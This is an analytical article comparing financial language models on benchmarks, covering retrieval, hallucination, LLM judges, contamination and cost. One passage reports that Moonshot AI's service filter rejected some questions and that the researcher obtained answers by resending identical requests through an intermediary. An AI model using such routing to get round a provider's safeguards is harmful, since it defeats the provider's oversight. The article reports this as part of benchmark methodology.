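| CFGPT2-7B | Finance-tuned | 47.5 | 8.5 | 11.4 |
| XuanYuan3-70B | Finance-tuned | 58.5 | 8.4 | 5.1 |
| DISC-FinLLM-13B | Finance-tuned | 13.1 | 2.3 | 18.9 |
| FinGPT-7B | Finance-tuned | 2.2 | 0.0 | Not tested |

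Fin-R1, one of the smallest models, was the best at this by a wide margin, though it still missed the gap more than half the time. Dai and colleagues credit its reinforcement learning, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DianJin-R1-32B had similar training and did much worse in Chinese. The paper doesn't report this measure for the proprietary models, so we don't know whether Fin-R1 would beat them.

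Comparisons with the proprietary models on the other scores need caution too. All five general models, including GPT-5.1-mini, are listed as scoring 90.91% on complete questions about portfolio management. The finance-tuned models answered four such questions, and no number of correct answers out of four gives 90.91%. Either the general models answered a different set of questions or the figures contain an error. Both problems would prevent the direct comparison that a shared benchmark is meant to allow.

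### FinGPT in these tests

BizFinBench.v2, FinIndices, FinTrust and the error-detection benchmark test newer finance-tuned models but no FinGPT model, so their results can't be quoted as scores for FinGPT. RealFin includes one FinGPT model, a multi-task adapter on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2023.

That adapter answered 8 of 366 complete English questions correctly. Random guessing among three or four options would have scored far higher, so the result reflects a failure to give usable answers as well as any lack of knowledge. Dai and colleagues found that FinGPT often produced words such as "positive" or "negative", or fragments of text, when asked for a reasoned choice. This fits the July 2025 re-test, in which FinGPT did well mainly on tasks it had been trained on. The adapter is unsuitable for exam questions, but without the bare Qwen model for comparison, we can't tell how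 much of the failure the adapter caused.

FinGPT is also among the 30 models that Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) evaluate by skill in *From Scores to Skills*. They argue that a single overall score hides what a model knows. On one version of FinQA that they cite, GPT-4o and FinMA had similar overall scores, but GPT-4o was better at calculations such as the net change in cash, while FinMA was better at identifying items such as total equity. The similar overall scores are surprising, since FinMA scored very low on FinQA elsewhere, and may depend on the version or the scoring.

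In their method, experts label each question with the accounting concepts it requires, and a statistical model estimates which concepts each language model has mastered from its right and wrong answers. The estimates place FinGPT close to Fin-Qwen, another finance-tuned model, with similar strengths in regulation and macroeconomics. The new dataset has only 210 questions, three written for each of 70 concepts, so a single lucky answer can noticeably change a model's profile.

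### The case for small tuned models

Small finance-tuned models are cheap to run, let firms keep their data in-house, and can specialise. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 gigabytes of memory, and Dai and colleagues ran theirs on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes. Qwen3-235B needs about 470 gigabytes at the same precision, and so requires several data-centre processors.

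Low cost and local operation are good reasons to choose a small open-weight model whether or not it is tuned for finance, so the argument for a finance-tuned one has to rest on its specialisation. Qwen3-8B, a general model, fits on the same graphics card as the finance-tuned DianJin-R1-7B, keeps data just as private and is far better at finding errors in documents.

In these benchmarks, the evidence supports tuning a model for a particular job more than downloading one labelled "financial". A tuned Qwen3-14B improved by 10.7 points at finding errors, and a tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B improved by 8.5 points at deriving single indicators. Both developers started with a recent base model and trained it on the kind of task they tested. By contrast, Fin-R1 scored lower than its base in both tests that included it, and DianJin-R1-7B gained too little to make up for its older base.

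A bank considering this route would need training examples and a test set drawn from its own documents, because both gains were measured using training and test questions made by the same process. The cost comparison should include checking the examples, which may be the largest expense if experts do it. The bank should also repeat the privacy and missing-information tests after tuning, since the model could score higher on the main task while getting worse at either.

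## A controlled comparison on company annual reports

Every model that He and colleagues tested on finding errors failed on long documents. Annual reports are among the longest documents that analysts read, and some run to more than 700 pages. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software cuts the report into passages and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software also turns the question into an embedding, finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to it, and gives the model only those passages. An answer can then be wrong because the software picked the wrong passages or because the model misread the right ones.

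### FinanceBench and the 19% score

*FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023), an early test, measured how much depends on the first step. Its 10,231 questions cover 40 companies listed in the United States and draw on 361 filings from 2015 to 2023. Most of them, 7,983, came from templates filled with figures from the accounts, such as Boeing's cost of goods sold in 2022. Annotators with finance backgrounds wrote another 1,323 for particular companies, and the remaining 925 were 25 standard questions asked about each of 37 companies. The team tested models on 150 questions, 50 of each type, and graded every answer by hand. Patronus AI, the company behind *FinanceBench*, offers those 150 free for noncommercial use and licenses the full set.

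GPT-4-Turbo answered the 150 questions in five settings.

| What GPT-4-Turbo had to work with | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 9 | 3 | 88 |
| Passages from a search of all the filings | 19 | 13 | 68 |
| Passages from a search of the right filing | 50 | 11 | 39 |
| The filing itself, cut to about 100,000 tokens if longer | 79 | 17 | 4 |
| The pages containing the evidence | 85 | 15 | 0 |

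The score rose from 19% to 79% with no change in the model. Islam and colleagues got 79% when they put the filing before the question, but 25% when they put the question first. The filings behind the 150 questions average about 117,000 tokens, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026), so the cut-off probably affected many of them. It did less harm than one might expect because nearly all the questions concerned the earlier parts of a filing.

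In 2023, Islam and colleagues considered giving a model whole filings too slow and expensive for business use, and their summary emphasized the setting with 19% accuracy. Later papers have repeated that result without the others. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) mentions only the corresponding 81% failure rate. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) gives 19% as the accuracy of FinanceBench's best model, which is 60 points too low even excluding the setting with the evidence pages.

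FinanceBench also compared an open-weight model, Llama 2, with a proprietary one, GPT-4-Turbo. When the software searched all the filings, both models answered 19% of the questions correctly. But Llama 2 gave wrong answers to 70% of the questions, while GPT-4-Turbo gave wrong answers to 13% and usually declined to answer the rest. An analyst using Llama 2 would have had about five times as many wrong answers to catch.

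### How Financial Touchstone works

Spörer, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, introduced the Financial Touchstone benchmark in 2025 and published the larger version described here in August 2026. It has 2,967 questions about 495 English-language annual reports from companies listed in 22 countries. Most of the reports cover 2021 to 2023. The same six questions are used for each report and cover the company's legal form, total revenue, revenue growth, three kinds of cash flow, business segments and key financial metrics.

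The software cuts each report into passages of 1,000 tokens that overlap by 200, so that a sentence at a boundary isn't lost. It selects the five passages closest to the question and gives the same five to all twenty models. This is the study's main strength, because no model can benefit from better search.

The reports contain about 83 million tokens in total, or roughly 168,000 each, and a model is given about 3% of an average report. Financial Touchstone therefore measures how well models read short extracts from long documents, rather than how well they would handle a whole report.

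An LLM judge, usually Claude Opus 4.6, compared each answer with a reference answer written by a human annotator. The judge's instructions allow for rounding and differences in units. For the key metrics, an answer has to include at least 60% of the figures in the reference answer and all the headline ones, such as revenue and net income.

The judge decided separately whether an answer contained a hallucination, meaning information that the passages do not support. Suppose a table in one passage gives revenue of 110 million for 2021 and 120 million for 2022. A model that reports 110 million for 2022 has misread the table, which is an error but not a hallucination, because the number is in the passage. A model that reports 135 million has made an error and also hallucinated.

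### Accuracy and invented figures

The published scores exclude the 575 questions that could not be answered from the five passages. On the other 2,392, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate at 88.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 86.7%. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came third. GLM 5, another Chinese open-weight model, was fourth with 82.0%.

| Model | Kind | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
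|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 83.5 | 0.13 |
| Mistral 3 | Open-weight | 81.3 | 13.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | Proprietary | 80.9 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 76.6 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4 | Proprietary | 71.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 69.2 | 4.5 |

Ranking the models by hallucination rate moves Gemini 2.5 Pro from thirteenth place to first and Kimi K2.6 from third to second, and neither Claude model is in the top five. Mistral 3 ranks fifth for accuracy but invented information in about one in eight answers.

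The top two models differ by only one hallucinated answer. On 2,392 questions, a rate of 0.08% is two answers and 0.13% is three. When Spörer also counts questions where retrieval failed, Kimi K2.6 moves ahead, with four hallucinated answers (0.13%) against five (0.17%). These results are too close to tell which model hallucinates less. But Kimi K2.6 is almost 7 points more accurate, so on these scores it is the better choice for someone mainly worried about invented figures.

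But that person probably also worries about wrong figures, wherever they come from. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 23.4% of the questions while inventing almost nothing, so nearly all its failures were omissions or misreadings. The scores don't separate the two. An omission is usually easy to notice, but a misreading can look normal, as when last year's revenue appears under this year's heading. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't remove the need to check figures against the report.

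*Show Your Work* (2026) uses a measure closer to what such a user needs. It tests small open models on 90 recent filings by 45 large American companies and requires each answer to include an exact quotation from the filing. A program, not a language model, grades the answers by checking the figures against the machine-readable tags that companies attach to their accounts. The paper's "confident-wrong rate" is the share of all answers that give a wrong value for an answerable question and still pass every check. An answer based on a misread table could count towards this rate.

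### What retrieval costs

Averaged over the twenty models, accuracy was 77.9% when the five passages were sufficient and 12.0% when they weren't. Since 2,392 of the 2,967 questions, or 80.6%, had sufficient passages, average accuracy on all the questions was

0.806 × 77.9% + 0.194 × 12.0% = 65.1%

Failed retrieval is the largest single cause of wrong answers, accounting for 48.9% of them. All twenty models received the same five passages, so the same 575 retrieval failures count against each model and are not twenty separate measurements.

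The same calculation narrows the gap between Claude and Kimi. When retrieval failed, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 12 to 13% of the questions correctly, which puts it at about 74% overall. Kimi K2.6 was one of four models that scored between 20 and 29% on those questions, which puts it between 71 and 73% overall. A bank using this retrieval software would see a difference of 1 to 3 points, compared with 4.9 in the published ranking.

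Spörer argues that a mid-ranked model with good retrieval might beat the best model with this simple retrieval. An average model would reach 77.9%, above Claude's 74%, if better software found sufficient passages for every question and the 575 difficult questions were otherwise no harder than the rest. University of St. Gallen's *New Benchmark shows* (2025) describes a follow-up study in which an actual attempt at better retrieval gained much less. The study used GraphRAG, a method in which a language model first maps the facts in a report and the links between them. GraphRAG raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 2.1 points, but also its hallucination rate by 6.1 points.

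Giving GPT-4-Turbo the whole report instead of retrieved passages raised its score on FinanceBench from 50% to 79%. Some models can now accept more than a million tokens, several times the length of an average report in Financial Touchstone. Spörer tried ten passages instead of five and found too little gain to justify the cost, but did not report testing whole reports. The retrieval bottleneck may therefore result partly from giving the models so little text.

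### The comparison with people

The human annotators scored 82.8%, with a hallucination rate of 2.8%. They worked full-time for several weeks, had no deadline and were told to double-check every answer, so Spörer regards their score as an upper limit on what analysts achieve in ordinary work.

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 all scored above the annotators' 82.8%, but the comparison favours the models. The annotators had to find the information themselves, and missing a page lowered their score. The models' scores leave out the questions for which the software missed the page. Spörer excludes these questions to measure reading separately from searching, which is reasonable for ranking models but a poor basis for claiming that a model does the annotators' job better. When all the questions are counted, even Claude Opus 4.6 scores about 9 points below the annotators. Even with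 the exclusions, Kimi K2.6's lead of 0.7 points is within its margin of error of 1.5 points.

A second mismatch may favour the people. Their score comes from the 2025 version of the benchmark, and Spörer has since rewritten all six questions and made the judge's instructions stricter. The University of St. Gallen reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro got 91.6% right in that first version and hallucinated in 3.2% of its answers. In the new version it got 76.6% right and hallucinated in 0.08%. That 15-point fall in accuracy is larger than the gap between first and thirteenth place in the new ranking. Some of it may come from changes Google made to the model, but the new questions and grading rules are the more likely cause. The human score might also have fallen under the new rules. The study can't settle which is better until people and models answer the same questions under the same rules.

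### Refusals that depend on the access route

Eight of the twenty models come from Chinese companies. Together they refused to answer in 18 of 23,736 attempts (0.08%). The other twelve models never refused.

The questions were purely financial, but the retrieved passages contained politically sensitive words. All three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. GLM 5 refused to answer about Ralph Lauren, whose American filing mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong. It also refused a question about the Thai energy company PTT for no apparent reason.

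Kimi K2.6 provides the best evidence about the cause. Moonshot AI's own service rejected 20 questions as "high risk", including six about Nintendo, whose report has no obvious political content. Spörer then sent identical requests through an intermediary, NanoGPT, and Kimi answered all 20. The published totals use those answers, so Kimi's refusals don't appear among the 18. The service's documentation, *Error codes*, attributes this type of rejection to a safety review of the input or output. The refusals therefore came from a filter around the model, and the model itself was able to answer.

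Using an intermediary does not always avoid such filters. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max returned errors on sensitive prompts about the status of Taiwan sent through OpenRouter. Spörer used the same model through OpenRouter and had no refusals. The difference in prompts may explain the different results.

A bank that downloads Kimi K2.6 and runs it on its own machines would avoid Moonshot AI's filter. Spörer reached every model through a hosted service, so the study didn't test this directly. Running a model locally does not remove anything its developer trained into it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that the downloadable Qwen3-8B censored 74% of prompts designed to provoke political censorship. Across nine open-weight models, slanted answers were far more common than refusals. Such slant matters little for a question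 about revenue, but it could affect a summary of political risks, and counting refusals would not detect it.

The 18 refusals are a minor nuisance for most users, but they are concentrated on a few companies. An analyst who uses DeepSeek's own service to cover Kweichow Moutai would encounter them regularly.

### Claude as judge and contestant

Spörer did not build any of the models, and all of them received the same questions and passages. The grading is less independent because Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked first, judged sixteen of the twenty models, including itself.

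Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how much such judges favour themselves. They used tasks on which a program can establish whether an answer is right, and then counted how often a judge passed a wrong one. Their measure is

self-preference ratio = rate of wrongly passing its own answers / average rate for unrelated models' answers

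A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78 and GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 0.98 on a test of following instructions and 0.93 on medical conversations, where the reference was a majority vote of several judges. The evidence about Claude models as judges is therefore mixed, and Pombal and colleagues did not test the version that Spörer used or any financial questions.

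The judge would have to favour Claude strongly to explain its first place. GLM 5, which had the same judge, scored 82.0%, 6.4 points behind Claude. If Claude's true accuracy were also 82.0%, it would have answered 18% of the questions wrongly, and the judge would have had to mark more than a third of those answers correct without doing the same for GLM 5. A smaller bias is quite possible. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did on the medical conversations, and a similar bias here would remove most of Claude's lead over Kimi K2.6.

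To check the grading, Spörer had other judges, including an open-weight model, regrade 100 answers. They agreed with the original grades in 89 to 94% of cases, which shows that the grades are broadly sensible. This doesn't rule out a bias of a few points, because Spörer doesn't report whether the disagreements tended to favour Claude. If the 100 answers were spread evenly across the models, only about five were Claude Opus 4.6's own.

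A change of judge creates a more specific problem for the hallucination ranking. Claude Opus 4.8, a later version of the judge model, graded the last four models that Spörer tested: Kimi K2.6, Qwen3-Max, GLM-4.7 and ERNIE 5.1. Those four have the second to fifth lowest hallucination rates, all below 0.9%. GLM 5, which is newer than GLM-4.7 but was graded by the earlier judge, has a higher rate than any of them. The four models may hallucinate unusually little, but the newer judge may also have been less likely to label something a hallucination. Both judges had the same instructions, and Spörer concludes from the regraded sample that the change of version did not matter. Having the earlier judge grade Kimi K2.6's answers would be a much more direct test. Until then, Kimi's rate of 0.13% is less secure than the 0.08% that the earlier judge gave Gemini 2.5 Pro.

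Before the full run, Spörer reviewed the answers that the judge had marked wrong for some of the models, and made 82 corrections to the reference answers where the annotator was at fault. This review would have missed cases in which a model and the annotator made the same mistake, because the judge marked those answers right.

At least one of the remaining reference answers is debatable. The expected answer to a question about Unilever's business segments in 2021 was a list of five "strategic growth spaces", such as skin care and plant-based foods, and only two models gave it. Many of the others named the three divisions under which Unilever formally reports its results, an answer an accountant would probably accept. *FinInteract* (2026) examines questions like this one, which have more than one reasonable reading. GPT-4o scored 37.0% on them when the obvious reading counted as correct and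 12.1% when only the user's intended reading did.

### Six questions and the models left out

Five of the six questions are about facts that companies publish in a fairly standard form, and all twenty models correctly identified Toyota's legal form. None is about whether a company's debts are manageable, why its margins fell or how it compares with a competitor. Spörer and co-authors had earlier identified 169 types of question in analysts' reports, and a stated aim is to extend the benchmark towards these.

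The task may also favor open-weight models, since the passages supply most of the knowledge needed. *JFinBench* (2026) tested newer models on Japanese professional finance exams without tools, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8 and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 83.4. Every proprietary model scored higher than every open-weight one. The 12-point gap is more than twice the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 on annual reports. The two studies used different models and languages, so the comparison is only suggestive, but open-weight models could plausibly come closer to proprietary ones when they are given the relevant text.

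Spörer excluded finance-tuned models, arguing that they no longer match large general ones. Results on the shared benchmarks also suggest this, but the study itself provides no evidence about finance-tuned models such as FinGPT.

### Could the models have remembered the answers?

Spörer writes that the reports, questions and reference answers stayed off the public web until the benchmark's release. That can't be true of the reports, because listed companies publish them. Spörer's own post of 18 November 2025, *FinancialTouchstone Dataset* (2025), also links to a free copy with 2,800 of the questions and answers from the first version. Mistral 3 came out two weeks later and Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, so the file could have reached the training data of at least some of the models. There is no sign that it did, and Spörer offers three checks to show that contamination had little effect.

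The first is the fall in accuracy from 77.9% to 12.0% when retrieval failed. Spörer argues that a model that had memorised the answers would not need the passages. The fall is good evidence against wholesale memorisation, but the task was to answer only from the passages. A model following that instruction should decline to answer when the passages are inadequate, even if it remembers the figure. Partial memory could also help a model choose between two figures in a passage, which this check would not detect. The four models that did best without adequate passages were among the newest, but they were also graded by the later judge, and Spörer acknowledges that the two explanations can't be fully separated.

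A better check would be to ask the questions without any passages. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (2026) did this for company revenue. A Qwen model came within 5% of the correct figure in 124 of 252 attempts, and a DeepSeek model did so about 84% of the time. Those rates may not apply to the smaller companies in Financial Touchstone, but they show that models can often recall revenue, which is the subject of one of its six questions.

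Spörer's second check compares how the models rank on American reports and on the rest. The rankings were much the same, which counts against the idea that some models had an advantage from having more American filings in their training data. But if a model had learned the benchmark's own answer file, its scores would have risen for every country, and the rankings would look just as stable.

The third check compares accuracy across report years. Accuracy was 76.8% for 2021, 77.4% for 2022 and 81.0% for 2023. Spörer would expect accuracy to fall over time if only the older reports had leaked into the training data. But even the 2023 reports came out well before most of these models, so all three years could have leaked equally. The check would be informative only if it included reports published after the models' training cutoffs. *Show Your Work* comes much closer to that design, because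 companies submitted 89 of its 90 filings in 2026.

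## Agent tests on analyst tasks with unpublished questions

In Spörer's study of annual reports, software picked the passages for the models to read. In an agent test, the model also has to do the search. For example, Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, asks how the number of shares Netflix bought back changed between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024. The model has to find two annual reports in EDGAR, the American regulator's database of company filings, and add up three monthly figures from the table of share purchases in each. The totals are 5,477,608 and 1,165,827, a fall of about 79%.

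The model outputs an action, such as a search, and a program called a harness carries it out and returns the result. The model then chooses its next action, and this repeats until it submits an answer. The harness determines which tools the model has, how much of a document it receives at once and what happens after an error. An agent's score therefore describes the model and harness together, and the same model may score differently in another harness.

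### The first Finance Agent test

*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Vals AI's test. Experts from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms wrote 537 questions in nine categories, and a second expert checked each one. More than half the questions fall into three easy categories, such as finding one company's quarterly revenue. The hard questions include how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions, given its cash and a limit on its borrowing. The harness let models search the web, search EDGAR, save web pages and query the saved text.

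An LLM judge graded the answers against a list of checks. For a question about Carvana, the used-car dealer, the five checks were gross profit per car in 2019 and in 2024, the annual growth rate, and two reasons for the increase. The judge also looked for anything that contradicted the expert's answer.

OpenAI's o3 came first with 46.8% when each category had equal weight, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 45.9%. Claude led by 52.0% to 51.4% on the share of all questions answered correctly.

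The open-weight models did very badly. The best of them, Mistral Small 3.1, scored 10.8%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 3.1%. Llama 4 Maverick made fewer than two tool calls per question on average and often tried to extract information from documents it had never opened, so its score is a poor measure of its knowledge of finance.

Bigeard and colleagues also timed the experts, who took 16.8 minutes per question at a cost of $25.66, compared with 3.1 minutes and $3.79 for o3. The comparison covers only speed and cost, because the experts' answers were the standard for accuracy and were not scored themselves.

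### Why scores from different versions don't compare

Vals AI has revised the test three times. For the first revision, in early 2026, it hired the data company AfterQuery to check the questions, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026). It also replaced vague dates such as "current year" with exact ones, changed the search engine, rewrote the instructions and switched to a newer judge. It then reran every model.

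The second revision was much larger. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) describes 927 questions at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. Tasks such as comparing the prices paid in past takeovers replaced most of the simple lookups. The harness gained a calculator and a tool for share prices, and each task has a two-hour limit.

Some checks are now also "dealbreakers", and an answer that fails one scores zero for the whole question. For example, if a dealbreaker carries 60% of the weight and two minor checks carry 20% each, an answer that fails only one minor check scores 80%, but an answer that fails the dealbreaker scores zero even if it passes both minor checks. A jury of three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grades the answers. Vals AI runs every tested model three times and averages the results.

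Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.4% on version 1.1 of the test and 51.5% on version 2, while DeepSeek V4 scored 60.4% and 44.1%. Both models scored lower because version 2 is harder. The gap between them also grew from 4.0 to 7.4 points, so subtracting a fixed amount would not make scores from the two versions comparable.

By 19 November 2026, Vals AI had moved to version 2.1, and most scores rose again, by very different amounts.

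| Model | Version 2 (%) | Version 2.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | 61.3 | 60.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.6 | 67.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max 0902 | 57.9 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 57.0 | 62.9 |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.8 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.5 | 65.4 |

The two DeepSeek entries changed places. Qwen 3.8 Max was less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5 on version 2 and 9 points behind on version 2.1. A quoted Finance Agent score therefore needs its version number, and a higher score on a newer version is not evidence that a model improved.

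### Scores in November 2026

These are some of the results for version 2.1 from Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Accuracy (%) | Cost per test | Time per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 69.5 | $4.83 | 3 min 28 s |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 68.6 | $5.85 | 20 min 32 s |
| 6 | Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 67.5 | $0.18 | 4 min 56 s |
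| 12 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 65.4 | $0.37 | 16 min |
| 15 | GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 65.0 | $1.03 | 20 min 6 s |
| 24 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 61.5 | $2.29 | 34 min 59 s |
| 27 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 60.8 | $7.98 | 37 min 38 s |

The ranking doesn't list licences, so readers have to work out which models are open-weight. FinFIRST and JFinBench classify GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash probably is too, since DeepSeek has released the weights of its earlier models, but a bank should read the licence and confirm that it can download the weights. The word "Open" in a name such as "Muse Spark Open" doesn't establish that a model is open-weight, because developers use the word loosely.

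Claude Fable 5.2 leads GLM 5.3 by 4.5 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 4.0. If Inkling 2 Small counts as open-weight, its lead over the closest open-weight model shrinks to 1.9 points.

### Which gaps are larger than chance

Version 2 scores come from 450 withheld questions. If version 2.1 uses the same number, a score of 67% has a standard error of

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 450) = 0.022, or 2.2 points

This error estimate is slightly too high because the formula assumes that every answer is entirely right or wrong. Partial credit and averaging over three runs both reduce the error.

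The gap between two models' scores has a larger standard error than either score, because chance affects both. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be √(2.2² + 2.2²), or about 3.1 points, and only a gap of more than about 6 points would be clear evidence of a difference. By that rule, Claude Fable 5.2 is statistically tied with each of the next 17 models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3, but clearly ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it leads by 8.7 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads GPT-6.2 Astra by only 4.7 points, so the list also doesn't establish that open-weight models have overtaken OpenAI's.

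Because the models answered the same questions, a paired comparison could be more sensitive than one that treats their scores as independent. McNemar's test, for example, counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A 4-point lead on 450 questions amounts to about 18 questions. If Claude and DeepSeek split only 60 questions this way, Claude got 39 of them right and DeepSeek 21. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven less than one time in thirty. If they split 120, the count was 69 to 51, and a gap at least that large would happen by chance about one time in eight. The published averages don't show how many questions the models split, so they can't establish whether the lead is solid.

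For tests with several runs, Vals AI calculates its error bars from how much a model's total score varies between runs. If three runs score 69.0, 69.5 and 70.0, the standard error is 0.3 points, and a 4-point lead looks decisive. But that error only measures how steady the model is on these 450 questions. A bank wants to know how the model would do on questions its own analysts ask, and the choice of test questions affects that estimate much more than variation between runs does.

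The model in first place has probably also been a little lucky. When dozens of models have similar ability, the top one tends to be one whose score was raised by chance.

### What an extra correct answer costs

The difference in price is much clearer than the difference in accuracy. A test with Claude Fable 5.2 costs 13 times as much as one with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, although Claude uses only about a third as many tokens. Running 1,000 questions would cost $4,830 with Claude and $370 with DeepSeek. If Claude's 4-point lead is real, the additional $4,460 buys about 40 more correct answers, at roughly $110 each.

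That looks expensive beside the $25.66 that Bigeard and colleagues give for an expert's answer to an easier question, but the bank doesn't know in advance which of the model's answers are wrong. Someone has to check them all, and at the experts' rate a five-minute check costs about $7.60, more than an answer from either model. Claude is also more than four times as fast, which matters if an analyst is waiting.

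More expensive models are not reliably more accurate on this list. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $7.98 per test and ranks 27th, while Inkling 2 Small costs $0.18 and ranks 6th. All these prices are for hosted services. A bank that runs an open-weight model itself pays for hardware and staff instead, and its cost per question depends on how heavily it uses the hardware.

### A finance-tuned model and its base

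None of the 38 highest-ranked models on version 2.1 appears to be finance-tuned. The 81 models on version 2 include no FinGPT, Fin-R1 or DianJin-R1 model, but they include Ling-3.0-flash-Fin, the Ant Group model whose score from Artificial Analysis was hard to interpret. Ling-3.0-flash-Fin ranked 26th, scoring 54.9% at $0.04 per test. Its base model, Ling-3.0-flash, scored 30.3%.

FinFIRST left open whether Ant's further training had helped, but the training clearly helped on Finance Agent. The gain of 24.6 points is nearly eight times its standard error and far more than the 6 to 11 points that successful tuning added in the shared benchmarks. An outside company also ran both models.

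Ant trained the model on both financial text and tool use, and better tool use alone might account for much of the gain. Ant also reported trying Finance Agent before release, so it knew the test's format. The best way to separate the effects of the two kinds of training would be to give the base model the same tool training without the financial text.

The gain brought Ant's model level with cheap general models. GLM 5.3 Flash scored 57.9% at $0.10 per test and MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 56.3% at $0.07, but their leads over Ant's model could be due to chance. Gemini 4 Argon led version 2 with 65.4%, well ahead of all three.

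### The case for withholding questions, and the objection

Vals AI argues that published questions eventually get into training data, either directly or through artificial examples based on them, so it divides each test into three parts. Version 2 has 27 public questions, 450 that companies can license for their own use, and 450 private questions that produce the scores. In the first version, models' scores on the withheld questions correlated at 0.98 with their scores on the rest, which suggests that the withheld questions are not unusual.

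Unpublished questions are an advantage over public tests such as FinQA, because developers can't easily train a model on questions they haven't seen.

Keeping questions unpublished means outsiders have to trust the scores. The harness is public, so anyone can rerun it on the 27 public questions, but with so few the margin of error is about 18 points, and a rerun could expose little more than a gross mistake. QVeris' *Why Do Top Global Models Still Score Below 58% on Financial Analysis?* (2026), a company blog post, describes a retest of two public questions and suggests that agents may struggle more to identify the right object than to analyse it, but two questions are too few to test that idea.

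Outsiders also can't check the reference answers for errors, and an example Vals AI published shows why they might want to. The question is whether the health insurer Centene had to pay policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. American insurers owe rebates if they spend less than 80 or 85% of premiums on care, depending on the plan. The model answered that Centene as a whole owed nothing, because it had spent 86.2% and 91.9% in those years. It added that the rule applies to individual plans, and that Centene had recorded liabilities of $238 million and $294 million under the rule at the end of those years. An expert could reasonably answer yes. The model's answer passed every check, although Vals AI requires each question to have a single, unambiguous answer.

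A developer could still gain an unfair advantage even when the test questions are withheld. To test a proprietary model, Vals AI has to send the questions to the owner's computers, so it relies on the owner not to keep them for training. A developer could also license the 450 validation questions and tune a model on them. The model would then have been trained on questions very similar to those in the test, much as FinGPT had been trained on other rows of the datasets used to test it. There is no evidence that any developer has done either.

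Vals AI could publish a table showing which models passed each numbered question. This would let anyone make the paired comparison between Claude and DeepSeek while keeping the questions private. Version 2 is retired, so Vals AI could also release its questions and the models' answers, provided version 2.1 doesn't reuse those questions. Finance experts could then check the grading.

### Who pays for the scores

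Vals AI has no model of its own on the list and says in *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* that it runs all its own evaluations. It paid for the original Finance Agent paper. It licenses validation questions and, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, offers software that customers can use to test their own AI products. It also markets its services to AI laboratories, so a developer on the list may be a customer.

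The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Vals AI. In the firm's announcement, *Investing in Vals*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that buyers need an independent evaluator when vendors grade their own work, and that keeping questions private and limiting the number of runs protects against gaming. They compare Vals AI to the credit-rating agencies Moody's and S&P. The comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because bond issuers pay those agencies, and many people blamed that arrangement for inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in model developers, including Mistral and Thinking Machines, both of which have models on the list.

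Outsiders can't inspect Finance Agent's questions, so Vals AI's commercial ties matter more than they would for a public test. None of this suggests that Vals AI has favoured anyone, and Finance Agent is much more independent than a developer's own report.

### FinMTM and the lead of proprietary models

Proprietary models were far ahead in a different agent test. In *FinMTM*, Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested models that can read images as well as text. Their benchmark comes from HiThink Research, the company behind BizFinBench.v2, and includes 1,000 agent tasks built around financial charts and documents. A harder version of the tasks replaced details such as the company's name with an indirect description, so the model first had to work out which company the question was about.

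Part of the score depends on the model's choice of tools. Zhang and colleagues compare its tool calls with a reference list and combine precision P and recall R into a score of up to 25 points:

25 × 5PR / (4P + R)

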